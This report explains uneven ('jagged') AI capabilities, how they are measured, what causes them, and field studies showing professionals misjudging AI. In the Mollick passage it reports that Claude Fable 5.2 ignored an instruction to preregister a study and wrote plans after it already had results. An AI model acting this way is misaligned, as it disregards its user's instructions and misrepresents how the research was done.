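# Jagged AI capabilities and the difficulty of judging how dangerous a system is

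## What a jagged capability profile is

AI researchers use the term "jaggedness" for an uneven pattern of ability, in which a system performs at expert level on some difficult tasks but fails others that most people find easy. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's top school mathematicians. Early in 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most of the leading models recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

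Uneven abilities make an AI system harder to rely on and its danger harder to judge. People form their view of a model mostly from ordinary use and headline scores, but the harm it could do depends on a handful of abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or assisting work with dangerous pathogens. Because abilities are uneven, ordinary use may not show how strong a model is in these areas.

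### The car wash and the clock

The car-wash question started as a post on the social network Mastodon. The person who posted it tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). In February 2026, Wunderlich put the same question to 53 models using software from Opper, a start-up that sells access to many models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 chose to walk. Wunderlich then asked every model ten times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right.

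Wunderlich also had the question put to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% said drive. The question is easy, but people choosing between two buttons without time to think get it wrong more often than one might expect. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, said that the failing models are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, so they answer without first generating any reasoning. Wunderlich ran every model at its provider's default settings. Size does not explain the whole pattern, though, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, passed all ten runs and GPT-5.2 failed all ten.

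*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined how the wrong answer arises. It measured how strongly each of seven models favoured walking as the stated distance changed, and compared the resulting curve with the one for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense. A model that correctly accounted for the need to bring the car would favour driving at any distance, so its curve would be flat. All seven curves instead had the S-shape of the coffee-shop curve, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The need to bring the car therefore added a fixed weight towards driving, but distance still affected the answer when it should not have. At 100 metres, the weight was too small to change the answer in six of the seven models.

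That suggests the models have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached the same view in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, using 1,145 similar traps, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of their 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. They selected questions that made models fail, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use. Some models recognised the trap and went along with the request anyway. When the researchers removed the surrounding task in such cases, the models could often supply the common sense that had seemed to be missing.

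Correct answers can also be misleading. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) paired questions of this kind with controls in which the hidden requirement no longer applied. Claude Opus 4.6, which answered Wunderlich's question correctly all ten times, was among the models that still tended to give the equivalent of "drive" on the controls. Its ten correct answers may reflect a bias towards that answer as much as an understanding of why it is correct.

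The second standard example is reading analog clocks from pictures. ClockBench tests this with 720 questions about 180 clock designs. In the highlights of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the best model reads the clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. The report's fuller account names the model as GPT-5.4 High and gives 50.6%. When models were wrong, their median error was between about one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, models that read the dial correctly almost always got the follow-up calculations right, so the arithmetic of time is not the obstacle.

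The usual contrast compares different systems, since the olympiad medallist is not the model that topped the clock test, but the Stanford report also has cases within a single model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about diagrams, charts and tables, within half a point of the best human expert, but it read 32.2% of the clocks correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, but it read 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

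Wunderlich's list stops in February 2026 and Stanford's chart in March, so neither covers the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Clock reading was already improving fast: GPT-5 High scored 11.1%, and GPT-5.4 High scored more than four times as high. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), a study of how image generators draw clocks, indirectly suggests further progress. It used GPT-6.1 Sol and recent Claude models to read the dials, which would make little sense if they were wrong half the time. Still, two models read every image, a third settled most disagreements, and the author decided the rest by hand. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models still show either failure.

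Other gaps have turned up since. In September 2026, *DrivingBench* (2026) tested whether four recent models could steer a real Toyota Corolla along a course of traffic cones in an empty car park. The car moved very slowly, and a person sat at the wheel in case of trouble. Only GPT-6 Astra reached the end, according to Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026).

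### The terms

A capability profile shows a system's performance on each task or in each domain, instead of as one score. A peak is a domain where the system is unusually strong, and a valley is one where it is unusually weak. The floor is the level the system reaches in every domain.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's capability profile jagged when it differs from the human one. Unevenness alone doesn't make a profile jagged, because people are also better at some things than others. A model that was strong and weak in the same places as people would count as smooth, and so would one that was better than people by the same margin at everything. The paper also proposes an index that reduces the difference to a number. Jaggedness in this sense surprises people because the model departs from the pattern of strengths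 and weaknesses they know.

A hazardous ability is one that could contribute to large-scale harm. The usual example is finding and exploiting software flaws. An average-case impression is a belief about a system that someone forms from ordinary use or from a score averaged over many tasks. A system's rank on the Arena leaderboard is one such impression, pooled from many voters.

An average score can hide a dangerous capability. Suppose one model scores 50 on nine tasks and 95 on a tenth, while another scores 54.5 on all ten. Both average 54.5, but if the tenth task is breaking into computer networks, the two models call for very different precautions.

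### Where the idea came from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in 1988, before it was called jaggedness. He remarked that machines could outdo people at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. Morris and colleagues summarise it as the finding that high-level reasoning needs relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. The clock example fits the paradox well, because the hard part is seeing where the hands point, but the car wash problem is just a few lines of text and doesn't test perception. Jaggedness, as people now use the word, therefore covers more than the gap between reasoning and perception that Moravec described.

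"Jagged" entered the discussion with a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who described a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment with management consultants. They argued that the line between tasks AI could and could not do did not match what the workers found difficult. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* credits the phrase to Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, called the pattern "jagged intelligence". He wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which."

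Karpathy contrasted this with people, in whom knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and develop together from birth to adulthood. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This correlation makes a small sample of someone's work informative about their other abilities. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.6 (a figure chosen for illustration). If a person is two standard deviations above average on the first, the best guess for the second is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation were zero, the best guess for the second would be average, whatever the first result.

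Employers and teachers often make this sort of guess without any calculation, and with people it usually works. A candidate who can prove a difficult theorem will almost certainly know that a car has to be present to be washed. The same guess is less reliable for a system that did not acquire its abilities the way people do. Wu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning also did better at resisting the traps in their questions, so a strong result in one area is still some evidence about others. But it is weaker evidence about any particular task than experience with people would suggest.

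Earlier writers on the dangers of AI mostly had broader abilities in mind. In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the power to steer events towards a goal in many fields with limited resources. He considered the chess computer Deep Blue narrow because it could do nothing outside chess, even though it had beaten the world champion. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

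Bostrom did consider uneven capabilities. One of his chapters separates six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He allows that a system might have some of these and lack others. But he also argues that a system with intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the rest, so it would close the gaps in its profile on the way to general superiority. He gives less attention to the question, raised by today's models, of how to assess a system that stays uneven for years, in ways its users cannot easily predict, while people are already using it.

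### Two ways to get it wrong

Someone who expects abilities to go together can make two opposite mistakes about such a system. One is to dismiss a real strength after seeing a blunder. IBM describes AI sceptics on social media who took the car-wash answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all. Wunderlich comes close to this when he asks how models that cannot keep the car in mind would handle real business logic or multi-step workflows. His question is fair as a worry about reliability, because a business process can break at its most trivial step, but the car-wash answers don't show what a model can do at its best. GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer in all ten of his runs, yet in the Stanford HAI figures it scores 86.7% on MMMU, less than two points below the best human expert. If one of a model's strengths were a hazardous ability, the car-wash results would give a reader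 no reason to suspect it.

The other mistake is to see a system do brilliantly at some tasks and assume it is competent at others where it is not. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, likened using it to talking with a PhD-level expert in any subject. GPT-5 High read about one clock in nine correctly. *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the same assumption in research on models that handle images. The models' success on complex visual reasoning led to the belief that they would also excel at reading clocks, but the paper's tests on real-world photographs contradicted it. This mistake can lead people to overrate a threat, since a harmful plan may depend on a step the model cannot do. It can also lead them to trust a model with work that it will get badly wrong.

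The same person can underestimate a model one day and overestimate it another, depending on which of its abilities they happened to see. Knowing that a model is jagged is therefore not enough to tell whether an observer has rated its hazardous abilities too low or too high. We also need to know which tasks the observer saw and how closely performance on those tasks tracks the hazardous abilities.

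## How unevenness is measured and what produces it

The car wash and clock examples show that models are uneven, but not how uneven they are or whether the next model will be more so. Measuring this requires putting tasks as different as contest mathematics and visual puzzles on a common scale. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed basing that scale on the spread of human performance on each task.

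### The jaggedness index

The method begins with the model's score on a task, x. It subtracts the average human score, μ, and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores, σ, which measures how widely people's results vary. The result is a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person, and a z-score of −1 puts it one standard deviation below. Morris and colleagues then limit the scores, so that anything above a chosen value C counts as C and anything below −C counts as −C. Their example is C = 3, which is close to the 99.9th percentile of people. Without a limit, one extreme result could outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could give an infinite score.

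The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, z′ᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores. J is zero for a perfectly smooth profile. It reaches its maximum, C, when half the scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

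| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. That distance is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives J values of 1.50 and 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro does better on both tests, but it improved much more on the visual puzzles, where it went from below the human average to above it. Its profile is therefore smoother by this measure.

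### What the index leaves out

Two tests can illustrate the formula but are too few to establish how uneven Gemini is, and Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to later research. If we added a third test on which Gemini 3 Pro did very badly, with a z-score of −3, its J would rise from 0.91 to 2.19, even though the model had not changed.

The choice of tasks therefore matters a great deal, and no list is neutral. Morris and colleagues consider three kinds. A list of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short enough to grasp quickly, but it may miss skills that have no human counterpart. A list of practical skills is easier for users to interpret, but one European catalogue has about 14,000. A list of what people use AI for changes over time and shows effects only after they have happened.

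In practice, people are likely to build a profile from existing tests, which cover some abilities much better than others. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted 15,934 research papers on language models into 14 domains of ability. Reasoning and understanding the meaning of language each accounted for more than a fifth of the papers, while six domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. Within a domain, researchers tended to study the same subskill repeatedly. The study counted papers, not tests, but an unusual strength or weakness in a rarely studied domain could easily go unrecorded.

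The human baseline matters as much as the tasks. In the Gemini example, the mathematics scores come from contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle scores come from the general public. The model is therefore 1.99 standard deviations above the contest entrants in mathematics and 1.02 below the general public on the puzzles. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 on the mathematics contest, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (figures invented for illustration), both Gemini models would hit the limit of 3 in mathematics, and the scores would no longer show the newer model's progress there. J would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

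Clipping is a bigger problem for judging danger. A model that matches the average person on nine tasks and has a z-score of 3 on the tenth, breaking into computer networks, has a J of 0.9. If its z-score for hacking were 10, J would still be 0.9, because clipping reduces the 10 to 3. Without clipping, J would be 3.0. The difference is also missing from the list of separate scores behind the index, because those scores are clipped too. Morris and colleagues admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and mention an alternative based on medians, but a single peak among ten tasks would have no effect on a spread measured by medians.

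J also doesn't distinguish strengths from weaknesses. The same model would still score 0.9 if it were very bad at hacking, with a z-score of −3. A system that beat nearly everyone at everything would have a J of zero, although it might be the most dangerous of all. The index can show that a model's strengths are distributed differently from people's, but someone assessing its danger still needs the unclipped score for each hazardous ability.

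Morris and colleagues also distinguish the jaggedness that benchmarks measure from the jaggedness that users perceive. The two can differ because users vary in how well they write prompts and bring tasks that no benchmark includes. Comparing them would show how far ordinary experience departs from measured ability, but the paper does not do this.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

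Karpathy's explanation for models' uneven abilities starts with how developers train them. As The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes it, progress is fastest where a clear check can tell right answers from wrong ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by running the code or comparing the answer with the known solution. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Because nobody has to mark the work by hand, developers can repeat the process on a huge scale. No such check exists for the quality of an essay or business advice.

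This account gives a reason to expect a peak in at least one hazardous ability, breaking into computers, because an attempt either works or fails and a program can check which. Karpathy's own examples of what the best coding systems can do include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The reasoning applies less well to work with dangerous pathogens, where many results come from slow laboratory experiments, although a model can still learn a good deal about biology from text.

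Models can still be bad at tasks that are easy to check. The time on a clock face has one right answer, but models were still poor at reading it in early 2026. Someone has to create the training exercises, and developers have much stronger commercial reasons to do that for programming than for reading clocks. These incentives also make Karpathy's explanation hard for outsiders to test, because the abilities that are easy to check are often the ones developers most want to improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on easily checked tasks may sharpen a model's peaks and that broader training data may smooth them, but they leave both possibilities for others to investigate.

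### The sliding puzzle

Gaps in the training data also cause unevenness. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a model simple enough to show the effect of one such gap. The task is the 15 puzzle, in which fifteen numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order.

Bhatia first turned the puzzle into a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each "sentence" starts with 16 symbols that describe the board, then lists which tile moves at each step and ends with the full stop. For training data, Bhatia generated a million random boards and had a conventional algorithm solve them all. A GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, then learned to predict the next symbol in these sentences. It had no other training, so predicting the next symbol amounted to choosing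 the next move.

On 3,000 new boards, the network played the same moves as the algorithm 2,996 times. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on the remaining two. It could not have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible arrangements and a million examples cover about 0.00001% of them.

Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The network made a few moves and then output a move for a tile that was stuck. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where the correct output was just the full stop. The network assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

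The reason is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards would probably contain none. Each training solution passed through a nearly solved position just before the end, but only after a long series of moves, and the network never had to start from one. What it learned worked for long solutions but not for short ones.

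The example also shows how a good test can miss a weakness. Bhatia's 3,000 test boards were random, like the training boards, so they were just as unlikely to include an easy one. The 99.9% success rate was correct for random boards, but it gave no reason to suspect the network would fail on a puzzle that a small child could finish. Tests could miss a strength in the same way. If a model's training covered some hazardous task thoroughly but its testers rarely tried that task, they could underrate the model's ability to do it.

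### Shortcuts

A model can also go wrong by responding to a familiar surface feature instead of the structure of the problem. In the car-wash question, the short distance pushed models towards recommending walking, even though the car had to come too. Another example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games released in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error.

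The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 wasted its moves in one game about combining keys because it mistook the layout for that of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

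Some failures had a different cause. In another game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never realized that it had to line up the container before pouring. As in many of the car-wash failures, the model had the facts it needed but did not combine them.

### A small experiment with known parts

These causes are hard to tell apart in a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data or which intermediate steps the model carries out. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by training very small networks on an artificial game in which every step is known.

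In each round, the network receives four weights, each placed in one of five slots. The total weight in the first slot determines whether the round is low, neutral or high. A high round turns a hidden switch on, a low round turns it off, and a neutral round leaves it unchanged. If the switch is off, the next round has a 1/2 chance of being low and a 1/4 chance of being high. If the switch is on, these two chances are reversed. The network has to predict these chances, so it must estimate the total weight in the first slot and store the state of the switch.

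Tsiokos trained the networks only on the predictions, then tested what they had learned about the totals using a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a quantity from a network's internal state. Training made the first slot's total, which the task required, easier to read, and the probe then identified it on 97–98% of the boards it had not seen before. For the other four slots, which have no effect on the prediction, the probe's accuracy fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% after.

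The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, more than thirty times better than the pass mark. But on sequences that Tsiokos constructed to test memory of the switch, the worst predictions were wrong by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The correct answers for "on" and "off" are the same distance apart, so the worst predictions were about as bad as if the networks had the switch in the wrong position. In a later round of the study, Tsiokos also checked all 24,435 possible sets of totals. Across three training runs, between 88% and 100% of the sets that the networks put in the wrong category were close to a boundary between categories.

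Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time to see what affected the errors. Some networks had also learned to output the totals, but this output did not feed into their predictions. Connecting the two cut the number of misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. Networks that received the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value misread at most 2 boards, while networks that received the same totals as ordinary numbers misread between 10 and 317. Further training could also destroy an ability. When he took a network that calculated the totals perfectly and trained it on the predictions alone, a single update introduced errors. In one run, it was still right on only 5 of 1,555 cases.

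These comparisons used the same training data, so gaps in the data cannot explain the differences. That limits how far Bhatia's example generalises. A model may have seen plenty of examples and even have the right information, but fail because the information does not reach the part of the model that produces the answer, or arrives in a form that is hard to use.

Tsiokos examined 162 difficult sequences and found 42 with errors above the limit he had set. He could link 20 of them to misreading the current board and 3 to the network's memory, but he could not explain the other 19. Networks that received perfect totals still failed some tests. The study was limited to networks with about 40,000 parameters, three runs per condition, and one family of games. Tsiokos says that larger systems would have to be tested to see whether they behave the same way.

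### A theory of uneven optimisation

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) try to explain jaggedness in general, using mathematics rather than an experiment. They treat training as a limited budget of small adjustments to the model. For each adjustment, they calculate each ability's share of the total effect. Abilities that the training objective rewards more strongly get larger shares. Their main theorem is that if the shares stay unequal for long enough, the abilities will improve by unequal amounts.

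Much of this result follows directly from the assumptions. One is that an ability's improvement at each step is proportional to its share, within fixed upper and lower bounds. Another is that training never makes any of the abilities under study worse. This second assumption rules out cases like Tsiokos's network, which could no longer do arithmetic after one update.

The proof also has a gap, because it uses only the lower bound on improvement. Suppose a unit of training improves an ability by between 1 and 2 points. Mathematics gets two units early, when each adds 1 point, and writing gets one unit later, when it adds 2. Mathematics has received twice as much training, yet both have improved by 2 points. The assumptions allow this, but the theorem rules it out, apart from small errors due to step size. The theorem does hold if the two bounds are equal, but then it nearly restates the assumption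 that improvement follows the share of training.

A second theorem concerns trade-offs. With a fixed budget, giving more to one ability reduces the minimum improvement that the theory guarantees for the others. The others may not actually improve less, and Shu and Wei accept that training in one ability can help another when the two use the same internal structure.

Shu and Wei also define jaggedness differently from Morris and colleagues. They measure how unequally abilities have improved, whereas the index J measures how unequal abilities are at a given time. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the z-score for mathematics rose by 0.30 and the one for visual puzzles by 1.49. This uneven improvement counts as jaggedness under Shu and Wei's definition, but it made the profile smoother as measured by J. Anyone comparing claims about whether models are becoming more jagged therefore has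 to check which definition each claim is based on.

The most useful part of the paper is its list of predictions, none of which it tests. One is that unequal shares early in training should predict unequal improvement later, and do so better than model size does. Another is that making a model bigger without broadening its training objective will leave some unevenness. Developers could check both, since they can observe training.

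### Are profiles levelling out?

J can fall because models' weak areas are catching up or because the tests are too easy. A perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50 on the mathematics contest and 1.57 on the visual puzzles. A model that got everything right would therefore have a J of 0.47, however far its mathematics had advanced beyond the contest. Gemini 3 Pro is already close to the ceiling in mathematics and has more room to improve on the puzzles, so further progress would tend to push J down. Clipping can also push J down, because once a model's highest scores pass the limit, only changes in its weaker areas can affect J.

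Some specific weaknesses have shrunk quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, the ARC Prize Foundation had recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September it recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the surrounding software it uses for like-for-like comparisons. Whatever caused models to mistake unfamiliar games for Breakout was not a permanent limit of the technology.

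How much this improvement reveals about other weaknesses depends on how it came about. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 essay, made this point with a sliding puzzle and other simple tasks. Its author was sure that models would master these tasks if trained on them, but worried that all their other training had not been enough. By that reasoning, a developer who fixes one weakness by adding nearly solved boards to Bhatia's training data learns nothing about other weaknesses. A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on games that require exploration looks like a more general improvement, but the score alone cannot show how much of it came from practice on similar games.

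Improvement on tasks outside a model's training would be better evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic claimed such improvement for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company as saying that the model is much better at controlling robots, even in tasks for which it had no explicit training. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it reportedly beat other leading models and most systems designed for robots. Physical skills are the weak spot that Moravec described, so this would be a notable change. However, the claim comes from the developer, and a simulated robot is easier to control than a real one.

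Ethan Mollick, who had early access to the same model, calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. By that term he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He says the model's jaggedness no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe.

Mollick's examples are mostly about taste and judgement. He asked Fable to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but "joyless", a fifteen-week course website with tests. After he complained, the model produced a children's game that involved ringing bells. It could fix such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it did not identify them on its own. Mollick also had it write an original research paper, which he thought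 was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper was 182 pages long because the model responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything.

Karpathy's explanation would predict this, since no program can check whether a website is joyless. But in the research paper, the model also plainly failed to follow an instruction, which is a serious fault in research. Mollick had asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the hypothesis and methods in advance. It did not, and it wrote some of the plans after it already had earlier results. Mollick adds that nobody, himself included, has fully checked the paper's results, so it may contain simple errors he missed. His post is a skilled user's account of a handful of projects he chose, and he says it is sometimes hard to tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste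 or a vague request.

Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still found the post a convincing demonstration of how capable AI has become, although he could not afford to try the model on such tasks himself. He also quotes Mollick on this jagged phase: "I wonder, a bit anxiously, how long it will last". Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was still bad at.

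Settling the question would take repeated measurements of successive models on the same broad set of tasks, which would have to be hard enough to register further gains in the models' strongest abilities. Individual benchmarks and users' impressions can show that particular weaknesses are disappearing, but they are much less informative about the gap between a model's best and worst abilities. Everyday use may be a poor guide even to whether a model has improved. thezvi judges that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that the difference shows on long, complex or difficult tasks. Someone who compared the two on ordinary requests could conclude that little had changed, even if the newer model's strongest abilities had improved a lot.

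## Field experiments in which professionals misjudged what AI could do

In experiments, management consultants and software developers misjudged what AI could do in their own fields. Many of the consultants went wrong on a case that GPT-4 was bad at, and the developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Professionals who use AI in their own work ought to be better than most people at judging its abilities, because they see it succeed and fail at tasks they understand well.

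### The consultants

The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4 as of the end of April 2023, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI as a baseline. Participants had a reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counts towards the annual bonus.

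About half of them, 385 people, had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to employees. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce good answers from simple prompts, and they describe such tasks as inside the frontier. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10.

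The other 373 people worked on a case outside the frontier. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, and only one answer was correct. They were given a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed how to read it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
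|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe project** | | | |
| Average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe project, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and reached the last one 25.1% faster, averaged over the two AI groups. The quality of their answers was about 32% higher. Those who had done worst on the baseline exercise gained the most, although the better half improved too. The researchers had people with experience in footwear design regrade all 18 tasks, in case the original graders had simply liked GPT-4's polished style. The new graders found a slightly larger improvement.

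On the brand case, AI lowered the share of correct recommendations by an average of 19 percentage points. (The paper's abstract reads "19% less likely", but relative to the 84.5% baseline the drop is about 23%.) The group with the prompting guide did worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, but this is weak evidence against the guide, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. Still, there is no sign that general advice on prompting helped people notice that GPT-4 was wrong.

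Readers would also have had trouble noticing which recommendations were wrong. Graders who did not know the right answer scored how clear and persuasive each argument was. Among consultants without AI, correct recommendations scored about 6.0 and wrong ones about 5.3. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations by 1.4 to 1.8 points, after adjustment for differences between participants. That is more than the gap of about 0.7 points between correct and wrong recommendations made without AI, though the estimates are rough because only 105 recommendations were wrong.

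The researchers designed the brand case to be a task at which consultants would excel and GPT-4 would struggle. They started from the cases that BCG uses in job interviews and revised their version through several rounds of trials. The 19-point drop therefore isn't an estimate of how often AI misleads consultants. If the researchers had picked a case at random from BCG's files, AI might have done less damage or even helped. They also used only one such case, which they call "an inherent limitation".

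Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not ask the consultants what they expected of GPT-4, as some laboratory studies of AI users do. They infer from the worse results of those who used it that people relied on it too much. The shorter working times fit that explanation, but someone in a hurry can accept a doubtful answer without thinking that the tool is good at such cases. Most people in both AI groups still recommended the right brand.

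### The developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that job.

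The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied that it would take 76 minutes with AI. Their estimates after the study implied about 80 minutes, but the measured result was 119. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine-learning researchers 62.

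The measurement is imprecise because the study had 16 developers. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% slower to 39% slower. Even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving that the developers believed they had made, so the evidence that they misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence for the size of the slowdown.

The models may have written good code and still slowed the developers down, because the developers already knew what to write and counted all the time they spent on a job, including any prompting, waiting and correcting. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to experienced people working on mature projects with high standards. They warn against concluding that AI is useless to developers in general. Fewer than half of the developers in the study had used Cursor before.

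### What METR's later work changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents that can work through a task on their own. The trial covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

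METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because the trial was losing the developers and tasks that would have benefited most from AI. More developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

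The 2025 slowdown is therefore no longer a good description of how AI affects developers' speed. But the follow-up measured how long tasks took, and a later speed-up does not change the fact that the developers misjudged the earlier tools.

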